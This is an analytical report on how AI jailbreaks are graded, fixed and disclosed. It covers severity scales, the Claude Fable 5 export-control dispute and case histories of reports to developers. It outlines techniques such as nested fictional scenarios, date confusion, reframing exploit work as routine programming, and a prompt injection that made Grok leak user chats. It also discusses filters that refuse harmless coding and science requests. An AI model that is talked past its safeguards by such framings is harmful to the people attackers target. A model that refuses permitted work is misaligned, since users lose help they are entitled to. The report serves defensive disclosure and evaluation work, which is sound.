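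*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Until then, developers had usually compared each model with its predecessor. A ranking across developers can help by showing which safeguards are weak, but it does not show how urgently an engineer should treat a particular report.

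### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive security work. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

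The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? | Existing tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
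| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

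Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps experts as well as novices, and lower if many of its outputs are useless and the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the good ones. When scoring ease of weaponization, the assessor assumes that the attacker already knows the technique.

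Two rules govern the result. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique may be. Otherwise the calculated level is a floor, so the assessor may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
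- The developer has no way to mitigate the problem soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially greater risk.

Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic rates a database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0, and a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4.

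The floor stops a developer from calculating a high level and then assigning a lower one. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the developer also chooses the four scores that determine the level. A company that wanted a lower grade could give capability gain a lower score.

### The same behaviour at two dates

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging component.

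Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The attacker could then have broken into a huge number of systems whose owners had no warning. An assessor would have rated the capability gain as high and then scored the other three axes.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell in the same way. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing beyond that baseline. Capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

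This makes sense for a company deciding which report to deal with first, but it also means that delay can lower a grade. If a developer takes three months to assess a report and other models catch up in the meantime, a finding that was severe when reported may be graded informational. Setting the baseline at the date of the report would prevent this.

A shared baseline can also discourage developers from fixing jailbreaks. If ten models had the same hacking ability and all had been jailbroken, each developer could point to the other nine and score its own jailbreak at zero, and none would have much reason to make the first repair. The *AI Security Leaderboard* announcement makes the related point that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest advanced models people can access. Assessors could avoid the problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models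 do when their safeguards are working.

A rival formula gives a jailbreak a higher score the more widely it works. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates a technique out of ten. The share of developers affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models affected for 15%, the number of subjects the technique works on for 30%, and the fidelity of the output for 30%. In its example, a jailbreak earns 1.5 points for affecting three of five developers, 1.05 for affecting seven of ten models, 2 for working on two of three subjects, and 2.4 for output with 80% fidelity, for a total of 6.95.

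0DIN's calculation ignores what an attacker could already do by other means. A technique that got every model on the market to explain a familiar attack could therefore score highly with 0DIN and zero on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN measures how well a technique defeats safeguards, while Anthropic measures how much harm it makes newly possible. A researcher who expects credit for a clever technique and a developer who worries only about new harm will disagree about the grade, even if both are honest.

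### How confidentiality lowers a score

On the discoverability axis, a technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is public. Techniques that standard testing could uncover fall in between, according to Mitchell. Oddly, this means a researcher's finding gets a lower grade if she keeps it confidential than if she posts it online.

It is reasonable to grade a jailbreak as riskier once it is public, since attackers are more likely to use a technique they can look up. But Anthropic also proposes to use the grade to decide how it responds. This gives researchers a reason to publish, because the same finding can get higher priority once it is public. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, but a researcher's finding presumably gets a lower grade while she waits for that agreement.

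Scoring a technique zero because it has been kept confidential also assumes that nobody else will find it. Software researchers shortened their disclosure deadlines once they stopped believing this. The draft seems to allow for rediscovery by giving full marks to anything very easy to find, but an easy technique that only one trusted person has reported qualifies for both zero and full marks. It would be better to score how hard the technique is to find and ignore the reporter's discretion.

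### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework by early November 2026. It, too, covers only cybersecurity. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which correspond closely to Anthropic's four axes. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the later one.

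The Forum kept the moving baseline, which compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get without it. For instance, an attacker who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic gains little, because criminals already sell that service. The rating would rise only if the model made the attack better than one the attacker could buy.

In its version, the Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and groups them, with capability gain and scope under severity and the two "ease" factors under likelihood. A top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, whereas Anthropic's top score requires expert-level help. The Forum's standard is probably easier to test, because a developer can run its own model with the safeguards switched off and compare the results.

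In the Forum's system, capability gain also sets both an upper and a lower limit on the other scores. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can still be rated more severe if it is broad, easy to use and public. The Forum's upper limit should prevent a trivial but famous prompt from looking like an emergency.

The Forum is also more explicit about what a score of zero means. Tom's Hardware reports that developers should handle a jailbreak with a zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and that the score does not mean the jailbreak is harmless or can be ignored. A technique scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. If the Forum gives no further credit for a reporter's silence, it has removed the odd incentive in Anthropic's draft.

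The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Under the framework, the Forum's members would still grade their own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary on Anthropic's proposal, warns that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It suggests giving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The concern about ownership is sound, though the commentary's author helped found OWASP's competing scoring project, so he has a stake in where the scale goes.

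The same commentary compares jailbreak scores to CVSS scores, which do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, but it has since replaced that approach. Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers pose very different risks even if the technique is identical.

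### Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Anthropic developed its scale after a dispute in which there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found that they could get Fable 5 to do some security work it had refused by presenting the request as routine programming. Anthropic says the model identified several software flaws this way and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

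According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials objected to the jailbreak but were also angry that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a clearinghouse to review such models. Nobody had publicly confirmed how severe the jailbreak was at that point. The restriction is therefore poor evidence that the government had examined the technique and found it critical.

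Anthropic argued to officials that the technique was simple, that other models could achieve the same thing, and that Amazon's report did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review the report (Fortune, 2026).

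Moussouris concluded that no jailbreak had occurred. She said the Amazon team had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Willison (2026) quotes her description of how the researchers then turned the model's repairs into scripts for testing the patches, by hand and in several steps. Techzine reports her view that finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day. She joined more than a hundred security experts in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

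Her view deserves weight, though she was reportedly the only outside expert to have read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. Anthropic's own tests also support her view. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends partly on how one classifies the demonstration. A script that checks a patch has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched program, so it can also serve as a basic exploit. Anthropic's later list classes repairing known flaws as benign work that the filters should never have blocked, but developing exploits as high-risk work that they should block. Anthropic eventually called the finding a borderline case that had entered the safety margin. That seems more accurate than saying nothing happened, because the model did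 provide help that its safeguards had just blocked. It is also compatible with Moussouris's main point that the help was not dangerous.

Under Anthropic's draft scale, the report would apparently be CJS-0, since other models could do the same work. The report still kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. A sceptic might point out that Anthropic wrote a scale that gives its own most embarrassing case a zero. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a version of this complaint, although it agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most. The rule about existing tools is defensible, but someone other than Anthropic should check how the company applies it.

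On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic has not said how many attempts or variations the 99% figure is based on. Resilient Cyber says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified the figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

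### Three kinds of repair

The quickest fix is to block the reported prompt. A developer adds the text, or a close match, to a list that the system checks before the model answers. This takes little work and rarely affects other users, since few people would type the same words by chance. But it does not fix the underlying weakness, so an attacker may only need to reword the prompt.

A more ambitious fix is to train a filter on the whole class of attacks the prompt belongs to. In 2024, Peng and co-authors studied how a developer could do this after seeing only a few examples. The developer generates many variations on each reported attack and trains the filter to recognise them, hoping it will also catch versions nobody has written yet. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 targets a behaviour in this way, and the company had it running within three weeks of the restriction.

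Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, an earlier filter system called Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which still leaves about 440 that worked. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of at least one success in 16 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice someone making them, but a system with a low average success rate can still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that a December 2026 tracker from the testing company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

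The developer can also retrain the model so that it refuses by itself. This protects users who run the model without the developer's filters, and for an open-weight model it may be the only fix included in each new download. But retraining takes longer than changing a filter and can alter unrelated behaviour, so the developer has to test the whole model again. The next model may also lose the improvement unless the developer trains it on the same examples.

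Developers usually combine these fixes with other safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model and reviewing suspicious activity afterward. According to Kumari, OpenAI is developing filters that monitor a model's internal signals while it writes and can interrupt a harmful answer.

No combination of safeguards is likely to stop every attack. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. In practice, it matters more how hard the remaining prompts are to find, which the proof does not cover. A safeguard that fails only after months of expert work is far better than one that fails in an afternoon.

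### The cost in refused requests

A developer could stop nearly all jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so a fix's success rate means little unless we also know how it affects harmless requests. Anthropic admits that the new Fable 5 filter flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of every million coding requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 99 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever harmful requests are rare.

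Refusals already made Fable 5 less useful before the new filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Since the test covers science, filters for fields other than hacking probably caused most of the drop. While writing the Resilient Cyber commentary, its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the filter handed his request to an older model.

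When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the fix for the Amazon technique may partly have changed which model carries it out. That fits Anthropic's view that only capabilities unique to Fable 5 are dangerous, but it makes the 99% figure a weaker measure of harm prevented.

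Outside tests have begun to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. If a developer fixed a jailbreak by making its model refuse far more often, the model should score higher on one part of such an index and lower on another.

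### What "resolved" means to each side

A developer may mark a report as resolved when the prompt in it no longer works on the current model. The researcher may expect the technique itself to have stopped working, even when the prompt is reworded or applied to another subject. They can therefore disagree about whether the same model has been fixed, and both be right by their own standards. At least one researcher has reported that a jailbreak worked again after the model's developer had called it resolved.

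A developer that grades a finding as informational may close the report without changing the model, and the researcher then sees the same label she would see for a repair. The developer may also have responded in a way the researcher cannot see, such as by monitoring accounts more closely. The prompt still works, so she reasonably concludes that nobody has fixed anything.

Most safeguards make an attack succeed less often but don't eliminate it, so a useful reply to a report would include the attack's success rate. The developer could state which version it tested, how many attempts and variations it tried, how often the attack succeeded before and after the change, and whether the model refused more harmless requests afterward. It could do this without revealing how the filter works. The researcher could then repeat the test on later versions if she still had an account and permission to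 use it for testing.

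## What happened when researchers reported flaws

Most reports to AI developers never become public. The public usually learns of one because the researcher wrote about it or because CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note. In the known cases, developers' responses range from a fix and a thank-you within seven weeks to only an automated email.

### Early reports, 2021 to 2023

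Researchers found flaws in commercial language systems before ChatGPT existed. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues showed that invisible characters could cause errors in translation services and filters for abusive comments. One hidden character could noticeably worsen a model's output, and three could break most of the models they tested. The attacks worked on services from Google and Microsoft and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face.

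In *Trojan Source* (2021), Boucher and Anderson then used hidden characters to attack program code. They reported the flaw to 19 software suppliers under a 99-day embargo. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine committed to a patch. The flaw was in ordinary programming tools, so these responses are weak evidence of how an AI team would treat a report about a model. But they do show that researchers can report a flaw to many affected companies at once and have every report received.

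The best-known early report of a chatbot flaw came from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. In July 2023, they found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word could make it print passages memorised in training, some of which contained people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, following the 90-day disclosure period common in software security.

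About a week after publication, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to treat such requests as a possible violation of its rules. The researchers had already warned that blocking requests in this way would not fix the flaw, because the model still contains the memorised text.

*Jailbroken* (2023) examines why safety training fails. Its researchers sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies acknowledged the work, but that doesn't show whether either changed anything. The published paper describes the attacks and omits the prompts for the strongest ones, to make misuse harder while the developers dealt with the problems.

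### Time Bandit, a jailbreak that OpenAI fixed

The clearest good outcome followed the report of Time Bandit, a jailbreak of ChatGPT that relied on confusion about historical dates. The researcher David Kuszmar discovered it in November 2024 and, according to SC Media, ultimately reported it through CERT/CC. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

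CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes the centre's own tests. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt and warned that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row. The report was probably easier to accept than most, because the fault was easy to reproduce and one of OpenAI's own safeguards had evidently classified the request as forbidden without stopping the answer.

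OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by the time CERT/CC published its note. A spokesperson thanked the reporter and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. Neither the statement nor the note includes details of what OpenAI changed or how often the jailbreak worked afterwards, so outsiders can't tell how well the fix held.

The note is also inconsistent with the form below it, which has an entry for each company. OpenAI's entry lists its status as "Unknown" and says that CERT/CC has received no statement, although the spokesperson's statement appears a few lines above. Presumably someone has to fill in the form separately, and nobody did. Anyone who measured OpenAI's responsiveness from the form alone would count the company as unresponsive, even though it thanked the reporter and made a change.

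Kuszmar later found more jailbreaks. In a magazine article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), he called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale research into the safety of language models.

### Two jailbreaks and eight products

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published a broader note, VU#667211, about two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots. Kuszmar had reported the first, called Inception, which used one fictional scenario set inside another. Jacob Liddle had reported the second, which used questions about how a model should refuse.

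According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), almost the same wording worked on every affected product, which the centre took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. The first jailbreak, Inception, affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's model. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered both low severity on their own, but thought that their reach across so many services increased the risk of abuse.

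The table sets out the note's entry for each developer. The days run from CERT/CC's notice to publication.

| Developer | Notified (2025) | Days before publication | Status for Inception | Status for the second jailbreak | Statement in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
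| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | No entry | – | – | – | – |

According to these entries, one of the seven developers replied. But the text of the note says that "various" affected companies sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It doesn't name or count these companies, or explain what they changed. The form was wrong about OpenAI in the Time Bandit note, so its entries here don't prove that the other six companies didn't reply. The text doesn't show that any particular developer fixed the flaw either. Anthropic, for instance, may have fixed Claude and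 told CERT/CC, or it may not have read the report.

DeepSeek's entry is the only one that gives a developer's reasoning. The reported example apparently showed the model revealing its internal parameters and system prompt. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. That is plausible, because models readily invent such details when asked. The company accepted that the prompt was a jailbreak but denied that it exposed an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving the model's defences.

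The status "Not affected" is misleading because a reader who saw only that would conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted Inception. The text of the note lists DeepSeek among the products on which both jailbreaks worked. In its statement, the company describes Inception as a jailbreak and disputes what kind of problem it is, but doesn't claim that it failed.

Five of the developers had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17, all well short of the 90 days then customary for software. It would be unfair to treat X's missing statement like Google's, since even DeepSeek took 21 days to reply, longer than the 17 X had. Microsoft's absence from the form is harder to explain. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected OpenAI to fix the problem, though a company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filters.

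### A claim that a "resolved" jailbreak still worked

In December 2026, a Greek technology site reported a security researcher's claim that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude (iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026)). That July, the researcher and colleagues at CERT/CC had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his reports about this.

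The claim is unconfirmed. iGuRu.gr links to a magazine article published in July, months before the new test, so the article cannot support what the researcher says he found. To check the claim, someone would need to know which version of Claude he used, how many times he tried and what the model produced.

If the researcher is right, Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, lost the fix in a later version, or made the jailbreak rarer without stopping it. His strongest point is that the prompts were identical, since even a basic blocklist would catch them. If Anthropic ever had such a block, it either removed it or failed to carry it over.

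The "resolved" label would be a problem in any of these cases, because it gives researchers no reason to keep testing and the public no reason to worry. CERT/CC's 2025 note does not show what Anthropic did, because its entry for the company is blank.

The researcher also connects the jailbreak to incidents in which Claude agents entered other organisations' systems. Rerunning one prompt in a chatbot cannot support that much larger claim, because Inception concerns the answers a user can extract and the incidents involved actions that agents took with access to tools.

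### Reports that drew little or no reply

In May 2025, Michael Fire, Lior Rokach and other researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel reported that one jailbreak could make several leading chatbots answer a wide range of forbidden questions. They had warned the developers and called the replies "underwhelming". Landymore reports in *It’s Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that some companies never answered and others said jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounties.

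The method the Ben-Gurion researchers reported was already public. Someone had posted it on Reddit months before, according to Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, and Landymore says it was more than seven months old. The case is therefore a poor test of whether developers welcome new findings, because some may already have known about the method and seen no reason to discuss it. But the failure to fix the problem looks worse, because the developers could not rely on an embargo to keep the method from attackers, and it still worked on many of their models.

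Landymore's headline says the companies "don't care", which overstates the evidence. A company that calls a report out of scope has at least read it, and may pass it to another team without telling the researcher. The accounts also don't say which developers were silent, how long the researchers waited, or how many developers they contacted, so "some" silent companies could mean two of three or two of ten.

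In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In an article published about ten months later, in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that he received only an automated response.

The case is striking because Barton-Cooper used the address the company gives for safety reports and did not ask for a reward, so there was no payment to dispute. The account mentions screenshots and redacted evidence, but not whether the email described the technique. If it did not, an engineer would have had to write back for details to reproduce the jailbreak, so the omission would have been a reason to reply.

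Barton-Cooper is also the only source for this account. SpaceXAI may have investigated the report, or even blocked the technique, without telling him. However, a researcher who hears nothing cannot know whether it is safe to publish.

The same company later received a report of a prompt injection that made Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an attacker. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, devised the attack, and the company learned of the flaw in June 2026. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica reported on the attack in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

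This is evidence that the fix was slow, but not that SpaceXAI ignored the report, because SC Media doesn't say whether the company replied. At most 80 days had passed between the report and the SC Media article, so a researcher who followed the 90-day custom would still have been waiting to publish. But ordinary users could have their data stolen when they asked for a summary of a web page. SpaceXAI could not reasonably dismiss that as a problem of unwelcome text, and its bounty exists to catch that kind of flaw.

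### Why a developer might not answer

The best-supported explanation is that developers consider jailbreaks outside the scope of their reporting programs. Some developers gave this reason in the Ben-Gurion case, and the written policies are consistent with it, since almost none of the companies in the Edinburgh study say they accept jailbreaks. Staff who check each report against a list of eligible flaws will close most jailbreak reports quickly, and may not ask whether anyone else in the company should see them.

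A bounty's scope explains why a developer would refuse a report much better than why it would not reply, since the developer could tell the researcher in one sentence that the report is ineligible. Scope also cannot explain the handling of the Grok data theft report, which seems to fall within the rules, or of Barton-Cooper's email, which he sent to the address for reports that the bounty excludes.

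Reports may also reach the wrong people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, and that in their experience the reporter has to contact someone on that team personally. Gleave has such contacts, but a student who finds the same jailbreak probably doesn't. Anthropic's documents give conflicting email addresses, and CERT/CC listed Grok under X, the social network, both of which could misdirect reports.

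This explanation is based on real experience, though nobody has counted how often it happens. It doesn't fit the xAI case well, because Barton-Cooper used the address the company had chosen. If nobody was reading that inbox, the fault would lie with the company's staffing, not the researcher's choice of address.

A third possibility is that developers receive more reports than they can handle. The rise in duplicate reports to Google shows that the load on security teams has grown, and safety inboxes presumably also collect complaints, spam and prompts that only make a model swear. A serious report could easily go unread among them. But no developer has blamed a backlog for any of the unanswered reports described here. A backlog also explains a delay of several weeks better than one of ten months, particularly for an email about chemical weapons, which even crude sorting should move to the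 top.

Developers may also stay quiet because they have no fix to offer. Google argues against a jailbreak bounty partly for this reason. The Ben-Gurion researchers' recommendations, as Abdullahi lists them, include training models only on carefully selected data and developing ways to make a model forget what it has learned. A security team could not do either in response to an email. Developers that expect new jailbreaks soon may also see little point in discussing each one at length.

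The cases only partly support this explanation. OpenAI's fix for Time Bandit and Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 show that developers can act against a particular technique even if they can't stop all jailbreaks. Developers can also reply without having a complete fix. DeepSeek had no fix to announce, but it answered CERT/CC in three weeks, explained why it disagreed with part of the report and promised further work.

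The most troubling explanation is that developers fear lawsuits. If someone used a jailbreak to injure people and the victims sued, a detailed reply to a researcher would prove that a responsible employee had read and understood the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this explanation with the legal scholars' warning about written records and an example of lobbying. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash.

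This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, as any large company would, but not that anyone left a report unanswered for that reason. The companies' positions on the bill also don't match their records of replying to researchers. OpenAI supported the bill but publicly thanked the person who reported Time Bandit, while Anthropic opposed it and now faces a claim that it ignored a researcher. The lobbying episode doesn't involve xAI, the company that never properly answered Barton-Cooper.

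Ignoring a report would also be an unreliable defence, because the researcher keeps a copy of the email and an automated response helps prove it arrived. A court might well think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that examined it and reached a reasonable conclusion. The scholars' argument is stronger for records that a developer creates itself, such as an internal test that nobody outside the company would otherwise know about. If a lawsuit or a former employee made internal emails public, they could show whether the same fear has ever kept a developer from answering an outside report.

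More than one of these explanations can apply to the same report. If a report reaches a crowded inbox, falls outside the bounty program and has no obvious fix, nobody in the company has a strong reason to answer it. Developers could therefore ignore many serious reports without anyone deciding to conceal a flaw.

### Why nobody can calculate a response rate

A developer response rate calculated from these cases would be close to meaningless, because the public sees only a small and unusual selection of reports.

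Most accounts of how developers respond come from researchers, and those who feel ignored have more reason to share theirs. A researcher who gets a quick reply and a fix may mention it only at the end of a technical paper, or not at all. Journalists also prefer to write about companies that ignored a warning than about companies that responded.

Non-disclosure agreements prevent many satisfied reporters from describing their experience publicly. If OpenAI or Anthropic fixed a jailbreak from its biology programme the same day it was reported, the participant who found it would need permission to describe the exchange. These programmes have the highest rewards and clearest procedures, so they may well produce the best responses. They may also disappoint some participants, who are bound by the same restrictions.

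A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose developers handle 80 of 100 reports well and ignore the other 20. If one in ten of the satisfied researchers goes public, and half of the ignored ones do, the public hears 8 favorable accounts and 10 unfavorable ones. Developers would then appear to ignore 56% of reports instead of 20%.

The public record could also understate how often developers ignore reports. A researcher who gets no reply may stay quiet because the jailbreak still works and publicity would help attackers, or because she fears losing her account. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the opposite one.

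Even if every report were available, the response rate would depend on what counts as a response. The loosest standard counts any reply, including the automated email xAI sent Barton-Cooper. A stricter standard requires a reply from a person, and the strictest requires that the attack no longer works. Both companies contacted by the *Jailbroken* researchers acknowledged the report, which meets the second standard, but it is unknown whether they met the third.

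Response rates in the CERT/CC notes differ between the form and the text. Based only on statements on the form, the rate for VU#667211 is 14% (one of seven), or 12.5% if Microsoft is included in the total. The text suggests a higher rate but doesn't include a number. For Time Bandit, the rate is 0% based on the form and 100% based on the text.

The results also depend on when the flaws are counted. Grok's data leak was unfixed in August 2026, but if it had been repaired a week later, it would have counted as fixed within 90 days. Inception may have changed the other way, because anyone who accepted Anthropic's "resolved" label would have counted it as fixed until the researcher's new test.

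Trojan Source comes closest to a proper measurement of how developers respond, because its researchers sent the same finding to a known number of recipients and counted every result. Researchers could do the same with a jailbreak that works on many models. They would decide in advance what counts as a reply and how long to wait, send each developer identical evidence, and publish all the outcomes, including the good ones. This would still measure responses to only one report, and well-known researchers might get better treatment than strangers. Sending half the reports under an unfamiliar name would reveal some of that difference.

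Developers already have the emails, so they could answer the question much more easily by publishing how many jailbreak reports they received in a year, how many got a reply from a person, how long those replies took and how many reports led to a change.

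## Reporting through a third party

A researcher whose jailbreak works on eight products has to find eight reporting channels and agree a publication date with every company that answers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of form-filling. A third-party coordinator can take over much of that work. Its staff look for affected companies the researcher may not know about, set one embargo for all of them and publish an advisory when it ends, even if some companies never reply.

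Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, in some graphics processors, the chips that run many AI models. The flaw left data in memory where another user could read it. On one AMD card, the leaked data was enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. From September 2023, the firm worked with CERT/CC to coordinate disclosure among the major makers of these chips, including Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals* on 16 January 2024, at least 108 days later. If the firm had emailed the chip makers itself, it would have had to persuade competing companies to keep to the same disclosure date.

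### How CERT/CC handles a case

CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws since 1988. In October 2000, it announced that it would publish new flaws within 45 days whether or not a patch existed (Menke, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses that period. The centre thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter deadline would not help. It also opposes keeping unfixed flaws quiet because, in its experience, if nobody publishes them responsibly, the people who find them often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act.

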